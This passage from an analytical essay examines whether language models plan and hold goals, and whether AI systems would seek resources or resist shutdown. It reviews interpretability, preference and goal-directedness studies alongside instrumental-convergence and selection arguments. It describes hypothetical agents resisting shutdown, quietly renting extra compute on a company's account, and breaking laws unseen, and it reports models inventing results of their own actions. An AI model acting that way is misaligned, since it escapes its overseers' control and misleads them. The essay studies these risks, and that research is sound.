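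A company would be a better comparison for his purposes. Companies have money and assets, which no wild species has, and their objectives may outlast the people who set them. They also compete for land and electricity without hating anybody. The comparison also suggests a safeguard. Companies can own things because the law allows it, and lawmakers could refuse to let AI systems do the same. This would be only a partial safeguard, because a program can already control a cryptocurrency wallet without the approval of a bank or court.

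## What training builds inside a model

The harm an AI system with a cryptocurrency wallet could do depends partly on whether it plans and whether its preferences last from one task to the next. People who think language models have no goals expect to find only writing habits that resemble plans and preferences. Researchers have tested this by looking for plans in networks' internal activity and by giving models thousands of choices.

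### What each stage of training rewards

The text is already fixed during prediction training, so a model can lower its loss by anticipating the text but not by steering it. In the LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher who helped to study Claude gives the example of a question about what to call someone who studies the stars. The answer is "An astronomer", and a model can choose confidently between "A" and "An" only if it has already worked out the noun. Raising the probability of "An" from 0.5 to 0.95 would cut the loss on that word from 0.69 to 0.05.

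Training can also reward computation that helps with much later tokens, because it lowers the total loss over a whole passage and the network can reuse at later positions what it computed at earlier ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) defines "pre-caching" as computing something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict a later one. A network learned to do this on an artificial task. In ordinary language, the results mostly fitted a simpler explanation better, that what helps with the next token often happens to help with later ones too, though pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Prediction training can therefore teach a model to prepare for later tokens, but it doesn't reward the model for influencing which tokens come.

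Reinforcement learning rewards actions for their effect on the outcome, because it scores the whole attempt. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 60% of attempts when it reads the error log first and in 30% when it starts editing immediately, and it does each half the time. If a fix scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.45. Attempts that begin with the log average 0.15 more than that, so training makes the agent more likely to read the log, even though reading it adds nothing to the score by itself. A base model would read the log about as often as the people in its training text did.

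The reward stops when the attempt ends, so notes that would help the agent with next week's bug don't raise this week's score. Training of this kind therefore doesn't directly favour working towards anything beyond the current attempt. Even within one attempt, the agent may read the log out of habit or to get a working program, and its score is the same either way.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for this problem. It distinguishes what designers or a training process optimised a system to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Someone optimised the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle,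 but the cap isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls it a "mesa-optimizer" (from the Greek for "below"), and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

In their example, developers reward a program for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The program would earn the same reward whether it aimed for doors or for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it might skilfully make its way to a red object instead of a door. So even if reinforcement learning produces an aim, nobody can tell from the reward alone which aim it is.

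In 2019 this was mostly a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues' clearest example of a network that planned by searching was TreeQN, whose designers had built the search in. They also said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. So failing to find a search process inside a language model wouldn't prove that the model has no goals.

### Choosing the rhyme first

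The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model might improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

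To trace what led the model to write "rabbit", researchers approximated the network with a more readable one built from 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these two features in the original model and strengthened one for "green". Doing this at the line break changed which word was likely to end the second line, while doing it at other tokens had no effect.

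The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed them, the model chose a different phrase that led to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem about a bot named Claude, the original line read that its responses "were never flawed". With "green" injected, the bot "tried to be helpful and green", which no longer rhymes but leads grammatically to the new word.

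This is a small plan, but it is more than what psychologists call a habit, because changing the end the model represents also changes the steps towards it. It isn't clear how common such plans are. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools miss some plans. They also say their tracing method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

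Experiments in 2026 had more mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a particular later word and also shapes the text before that word to fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In models that planned, a feature for an upcoming word such as "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability increased with model size. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

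Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran the rhyming test on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, and did so more accurately in larger models. But altering that activity substantially affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. Information about upcoming text can therefore be present in a network without controlling what the network writes, so experiments that only read activity are weak evidence of planning.

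How far a model looks ahead also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that networks trained on artificial grammars carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths carried much more about distant ones. That makes sense, since the right first step may depend on where the path ends.

These results count against Newport's claim that a language model can't plan, because the network that chose "rabbit" had fixed weights. They don't show that the same network checks each step of a week-long project against an aim. The rhyme experiment found much of what representationalists require, an internal state that represents an outcome and helps bring it about. Defenders of the character view can also accept this result, because a model may have to plan as poets do to portray a poet well. Enactivists have no reason to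 change their minds, since nothing happens to the model if the line fails to rhyme.

### Looking ahead in chess

Planning a single rhyme involves little comparison of alternatives, so chess is a better test of whether training can produce something like search. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines how the network proposes a move without that program.

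They found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. Parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. Considering several lines is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by search.

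A network can also look ahead and then fail to act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that Leela's network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that the look-ahead is overridden by learned priors, roughly the general patterns the network has learned about what good moves look like.

This look-ahead came largely from training in prediction, since developers train such networks to match the moves that the slower search selects. Learning to predict a planner's choices can therefore make a network plan, which seriously weakens the argument that a predictor can't plan because it is a predictor. But learning to predict doesn't give a base model a preferred outcome. Leela learned only from games that both sides were trying to win, while a base model learns from writers who wanted many different things.

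### Are the preferences consistent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have stable preferences among such outcomes. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and required them to answer "A" or "B". They presented the options in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and averaged the results.

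They then looked for scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If its preferences are a jumble, no set of scores will predict its choices well.

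The scores predicted the choices of larger models better. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a cycle of preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also tended to value a first step by its likely consequences. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the consequences unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

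Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged" in AI.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of average human answers across countries. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, asking for a reason before the rating greatly changed some results.

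They then used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of lives from different countries. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, the model again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports something similar for 24 models. When models could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, they gave neutral answers to 48.2% to 100% of direct questions about their preferences, with the rate varying across models. Another 2026 study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options. Several model families often reversed their choice when the options swapped places, particularly for horizons of one to five years.

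### Can both findings be right?

A model can consistently favor one option when forced to choose and still have no preference strong enough to report. Similarly, someone who always takes the darker of two grey socks when she has to choose may truthfully say that she doesn't mind which she wears.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and they interpret this as indifference in a question that doesn't allow ties. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the scores fit the models' other choices much better. This is good evidence that the models have some ranking despite the order effects. But their method puts slight and strong preferences on the same scale, and readers may mistake the ten-to-one ratio for a strong preference.

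GPT-4o's neutral answers aren't decisive either. Developers train chatbots to say that all lives matter equally, so the neutral option may have prompted the model to give the approved answer. People with prejudices often give approved answers in surveys too.

The two studies also differ in how hard their questions were. A list that includes an asteroid strike and a free kayak contains many easy comparisons, and a model that knows what people generally like could answer those consistently. Its answers could agree closely over the whole list and still be unstable when two options are close in value. Mazeika and colleagues found similar rankings when they changed the language, wording and labels, but they ran those checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

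*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) adds evidence that an individual model's preferences are stable. Huang and Diggans asked nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, and the choice of model affected the answers more than the wording of the prompt did. But the models agreed little with one another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models' values converge. Perhaps this is because most training texts treat asteroids as bad but show no consistent preference among restaurants, so accidents of training determine which restaurant a model chooses.

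Another explanation is that one model has several sets of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's repeated choices mix several rankings. If a model ranks tea above coffee in half of its answers and coffee first in the rest, it looks indifferent on average, although each answer may come from a definite ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise argues that the setting in which people use a model changes its preferences. We would expect this if the character view is right, since different prompts can bring out characters with different tastes.

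Coherence alone doesn't refute the text-prediction view. Human judgements about good and bad outcomes are fairly orderly, and a better predictor of human text should reproduce that order better, which would explain why coherence increases with size. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data causes the convergence. To show that a model wants the outcomes it ranks highly, researchers would have to find that the ranking influences more than its answers to questions about preferences.

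### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first confirmed that the models rank religions, animal species, countries and policies consistently. Scores fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. For religions, species and countries, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so a general preference for saving more lives may explain some of the accuracy. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, where the outcomes didn't include numbers of lives saved.

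They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. In one version the model had ranked that outcome highly, and in the other it had ranked it low. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice.

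| Prompts compared | How often judges preferred work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement when a favoured outcome was at stake, but 25 did when the prompt asked for effort. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the work. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

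A good translator may work equally hard for a charity she loves and one she merely tolerates, so a lack of extra effort doesn't prove a lack of preference. The models may also have treated the sponsor as part of an exercise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because harmful outcomes did make their work worse. The models may really be averse to such outcomes, or safety training may only have taught them to respond poorly to harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models. They also mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences did predict advice about donations and refusals to help.

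This result should trouble interpretationists. The hypothesis that a model prefers one policy to another correctly predicts its choices but not its effort, so it predicts less than the same hypothesis about a person. The coin-toss test is a partial exception, because Claude's favoured outcomes affected text that wasn't presented as a question about preferences. Enactivists can say they would expect preferences not to predict effort in a system for which nothing is at stake. But they can't easily claim the result as proof, because a text predictor with no goals might also produce it.

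### How fully models pursue the goals they are given

All these preferences were ones that nobody had asked the models to act on. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked instead how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal in its instructions. A weak model may fail at a task while doing its best, so they compared each model's performance with what it could have achieved:

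goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of its abilities would give 17. If the model's tower reaches 16 centimetres, it scores 0.5.

The difficulty is estimating what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block, and used the results to simulate its performance on the whole task. A single measurement had a typical error of 10%, so readings of a 9-centimetre block would be off by about 0.9 centimetres. Averaging nine readings would reduce the error to about 0.3 centimetres. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes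 with random mistakes and irrelevant Wikipedia passages inserted.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them. The difference between those readings was far smaller than the likely measurement error. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built its towers without doing so, and they were poor.

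The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including one that tested whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it didn't come close to using its full abilities. If a model's drive came entirely from the character in the prompt, we would expect such instructions to matter more. A defender of that view could reply that the same default assistant character was present throughout.

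This test doesn't measure goals that a model might have apart from its instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measurement. The results therefore don't show that the models lacked the goal, just as a person who measures a shelf only once because dinner is ready still wants the shelf to fit. The results fit Dung's view that agency comes in degrees better than the view that a model either has it or doesn't. Everitt and colleagues also say that language models may not be best understood as agents.

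Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The researchers tested models from 2023 to early 2025 and left out reasoning models because those models often invented the results of their own actions. Today's agents complete far longer tasks, which would be hard to do if they skimped on every step, so they would probably score higher.

The closest follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B as an agent in a grid world. The agent performed well when the researchers transformed the grid without making it harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. This is some evidence that it had not simply memorised familiar routes. But objects that looked like goals and were irrelevant to its task still affected its behaviour, much as red objects might distract a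 program that had learned to look for red doors.

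## Whether resource-seeking should be expected

Developers don't usually ask an AI system to collect money or computing power, or to keep itself running. People who expect it to do so anyway have three reasons. The system might have a built-in drive to compete, as animals do. It might work out that money and survival would help with whatever else it is trying to do. Or, if many systems compete for customers, those that gather resources and resist shutdown might outlast the others. These reasons depend on different claims about goals or life, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

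### Drives that evolution built

Animals compete for food, territory and mates because ancestors that competed left more descendants. Some well-known sceptics about the dangers of AI start from this fact. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that because natural selection didn't produce AI, it has no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Marc Andreessen have argued similarly. On this view, an intelligent alien species might threaten us, since it would presumably have evolved, but an intelligent machine that we built would not threaten us. According to an article on the website Human Progress, the crucial question about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved through natural selection.

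This argument is right that a system can be intelligent without being ambitious. The best chess programs beat every human player but do nothing to dominate anyone outside the game. Heylighen's view that alignment is a less severe problem for systems with nothing at stake rests on a similar idea.

But both arguments rule out only what a system might want for its own sake. Banknotes are far too recent for people to have evolved an instinct to collect them. People want them because they can exchange them for other things, some of which, such as food, satisfy evolved drives. But an AI agent can get an aim from a user instead of from evolution, and money may help it achieve that aim too.

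Unlike chess programs, language models also have an indirect connection with evolution, because they learn from the writing of people, who evolved. People's letters, novels and forum posts are full of rivalry, greed and fear of death, and a model has to reproduce those motives in its text to predict such writing well. Shanahan and colleagues explained the Bing chatbot's remark about its own survival this way. Later training can favour an assistant that accepts shutdown, so these drives aren't inevitable, but we can't rule them out just because a model didn't evolve.

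### Means to almost any end

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any goal gives an AI system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. For example, a system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π can calculate more of them with more computers, and can't calculate any once it is switched off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the means Bostrom expects an intelligent system to adopt: surviving, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

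This argument applies to any system that pursues a goal effectively and can recognise that a resource would help, whether or not the system is alive or conscious. A chess program rewarded only for winning learns to protect its queen, because the side with stronger pieces usually wins. The queen is a resource, and the program defends it without being alive and presumably without feeling anything. But the program doesn't try to get more electricity to speed up its search, although a faster search would help it win, because it considers only moves on the board. A thermostat can't recognise that electricity would help it heat a room, because nothing in it connects a power cut with a cold room.

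Bostrom also holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so it makes sense to ask what we could predict if we knew nothing about a system's goals. Suppose a system must either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one outcome, and staying on lets it choose among three others. We draw the value that it places on each of the four outcomes at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require staying on:

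P(staying on is best) = 3/4

With n outcomes to choose from, the probability is n/(n + 1), so with 99 it is 99%.

The advantage of staying on comes from being able to choose among the three outcomes. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 0.75, while the outcome after shutdown averages 0.5. If chance picked among the three, staying on would also average 0.5 and would beat shutdown only half the time. A system that can't steer towards the outcomes it values therefore has no general reason to stay on.

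If the system's only goal is to fix one bug, an outcome is worth 1 if the bug is gone and 0 if it remains. Before the system finishes, shutting down is worth 0, so any chance of fixing the bug makes staying on better. After it finishes, all four outcomes are worth 1, including shutdown, so it no longer has a reason to stay on. Even a slight preference for obeying the user would then make it shut down on request. A short-term goal also limits the search for resources. Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or improve its own thinking, the milk would arrive later.

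How long a goal lasts may therefore matter as much as what it is about. An agent told to "fix this bug" might finish this afternoon, while one told to "keep this program free of bugs" never finishes. "Make this shop profitable by December" gives an agent months in which more money would help. Reinforcement learning stops rewarding a model at the end of each attempt, which is some reason to hope that models learn goals that end with the task. But we can't tell from the reward alone whether a model learned to want the bug fixed or to want the program to keep working.

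### From an example to a theorem

The example assumes that the four values are independent. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result without this assumption. In its setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states, a reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always acts in the best way for that function. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could remain produces a function that makes staying on best. Among all the ways of rearranging a set of rewards, those that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour staying on. If the rewards in our example are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these and another outcome gets it in 18, which is three quarters again.

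Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, over many possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from the state − reward in the state itself)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. The subtraction leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't affect, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either remain or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3. With γ at 0, the agent counts only the reward in its next state, so having more options further ahead gives it no reason to go one way and not another.

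"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates its theorem with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost kills the player if they turn left, but they can reach thousands of other situations by going elsewhere. Avoiding the ghost tends to be optimal across reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem covers only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman trained systems rarely behave optimally. They prove less about resources than about shutdown, and only conjecture that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that developers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random.

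### Costs and scruples

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Whether a system will seek resources depends on the drawbacks, the chance of failure and what else it could do instead. We also can't assume that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent system, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the system wants, and the argument is supposed to work without our knowing that.

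He then works out how a perfectly rational system with randomly chosen desires would behave. It would somewhat favour options that leave less to chance, allow more choices later, or preserve its present desires. He finds no bias towards survival or resources as such.

The preference for having more choices later comes from the same reasoning as the worked example. Suppose someone offers the system a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. It will probably wait on the first day, because it compares one prize with the best of all the rest. Gallow shows that this preference can also put survival at risk. Suppose the system can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it lives. If it picks a complete plan at the start, it will very probably play the first round, because only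 one of its many possible plans begins with the safe option. The case is artificial, but a company that borrows heavily to expand also risks its existence to have more options later.

Gallow finds preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. If a system keeps its desires, it can later choose the better of two outcomes by its present standards, whereas with new desires it might choose the worse one. If it values three possible results independently (either outcome with its old desires, or the outcome it would choose with new ones), keeping its desires is best two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires a system to preserve its goals. They argue that a system that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. That seems right after the change,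 but a system that has a goal today and foresees losing it tomorrow seems to have a reason today to prevent the loss.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: power would help with many goals, many systems would pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor. This is a good reply to anyone who infers human extinction from the usefulness of resources alone. It is less reassuring about smaller thefts, because an agent could quietly rent extra computers on a company's account to meet a deadline without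 wanting to rule anyone.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also criticizes how Turner and colleagues count reward functions. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 27 states and staying awake offers three, the best of the 30 is in Dreamland for nine in ten reward functions. By the theorem's reasoning, we could make most agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

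This objection succeeds against the counting version of the argument, but another version doesn't rely on counting. A system that stays on can usually still shut down or enter Dreamland later, so it gives up very little by staying on, whatever its goals are.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorem describes rearranged values, while an agent acts on the values it has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but it isn't luck that he doesn't commit one. Training also shapes a model's values, and he thinks language models understand morality too well to acquire disastrous ones easily. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours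 to speed up the research, as the system does in one of Russell's examples.

Thorstad is right that training doesn't pick values at random. Gallow likewise thinks a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else. But GPT-4o, the model in Thorstad's example, turned malicious after Betley and colleagues trained it on flawed code, so its good answers in a chat were easier to change than the example suggests. Still, the model took on a villain's values rather than a random mix, so the experiment also supports Thorstad's complaint about counting.

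### Which kind of power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and may accept some risk to get it. Survival normally widens the range at least somewhat, assuming a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power might widen it in every direction because they have so many uses, though Tarsney admits that this idealises them quite a bit.

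Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. We then can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option is a veto, which lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes and leaves the other three equally likely. The alternative is a boost, which raises the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The expected values for two different agents are:

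| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it chooses the veto. The other agent mainly wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so it chooses the boost. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power could correctly predict the choices of both kinds of agent.

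Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behaviour best when a system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be tempting for an agent with almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other pursuits. One agent's power also needn't reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

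Tarsney and Gallow both assume an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value, which doesn't describe language models well. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, so there is little reason to expect them to gather resources to satisfy their own preferences. An agent system that works for days on an assigned task is more likely to seek resources, even without preferences of its own. If it runs short of computing time halfway through, getting more may be part of doing the job well.

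### Selection by customers

A system might also come to hold resources without working out that they are useful. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and unequal success. AI systems can meet all three conditions, because developers build new models from old ones and companies copy whatever succeeds.

In Hendrycks's scenario, companies give AI agents broad goals along with restrictions such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes that restriction to "don't get caught breaking the law", and its agents do better because they have more options. Competitors have to follow or lose business. After the agents go months without an obvious mistake, companies stop checking their work, then give them access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks expects useful agents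 to spread in this environment, but also agents that only seem useful, are hard to switch off, or gain influence over their users.

An agent can be hard to switch off without wanting anything. Some banks still run decades-old programs because replacing them would be expensive and risky, and nobody thinks those programs want to survive. Agents that are hard to replace can also become more common over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run 100 easily replaced agents for every one built deeply into their daily operations. Each year they keep 80% of the replaceable agents and 95% of the built-in ones, and replace the rest with copies of the agents they kept, in the same proportions. The ratio of built-in to replaceable agents then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, each year, and the two are about equally common after 27 years. If companies made these decisions every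 month at the same rates, it would take 27 months.

Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that help them spread, often at others' expense. A lion can kill a rival's cubs without intending to pass on its genes. So this kind of selection doesn't require a goal or consciousness, and it requires life only in Haseltine's thin sense.

The traits that spread depend on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders favoured docile ones. Developers can likewise keep obedient versions and discard the rest, and fierce competition between developers needn't change this if customers want obedient products. In the example above, the result would have been the opposite if companies had refused to buy agents they couldn't easily replace. Boudry and Friederich also think AI development is far from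 typical natural selection, which works through small inherited variations. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors.

The comparison with domestication works best for traits that customers can observe. A breeder finds out whether a dog bites, but a customer often can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. Hendrycks points out that when people score a model's answers, they reward what they believe is right, even when they are mistaken. A customer may also want something that harms everyone else, such as an agent that breaks the law without anyone noticing.

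His historical evidence is weaker. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later programs such as AlphaZero taught themselves and were stronger but much harder to understand. This suggests that competition can favour performance over transparency, but it isn't evidence that competition favours selfishness, because AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue.

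Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. The Quillette article takes this possibility more seriously than instrumental convergence, because natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures and works as well in computers as in cells. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the argument from instrumental convergence weak and speculative by comparison. He is right that selection has the better record, and the parasites in Tierra are evidence for this. But going feral requires a population that reproduces outside human control, whereas a single capable agent with a long task could seek resources as a means to its goal in its first week, without ancestors or rivals.

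The different views of goals have different implications for each argument:

| View of goals | Inherited drives | Resources as a means to an end | Selection among systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text predictor has no goals | The model has no drives, though its text may express human ones | Doesn't apply, unless later training has produced effective pursuit of goals | Can apply, because a program can spread without having goals |
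| Only self-maintaining beings have goals of their own | Current systems have none, because nothing is at stake for them | Can apply to a system that pursues assigned goals well, even if they aren't its own | Can apply, and systems that had to earn their upkeep might acquire stakes |
| Goals belong to the character | A character may show human drives that the model learned from text | Depends on the character and on how long its goal lasts | Favours the characters that customers and developers keep |
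| A system has goals if they explain its behaviour | A system has a drive if supposing so predicts what it does, wherever the drive came from | Applies as far as the system's behaviour fits the effective pursuit of a goal | Can apply, and may produce systems that act as if they wanted to survive |
| Goals require an internal state that represents the outcome | A drive needs such a state, which training could produce without evolution | Needs such a state, and planning that connects resources with the outcome | Can apply without any such state |

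## What AI agents have been observed to do

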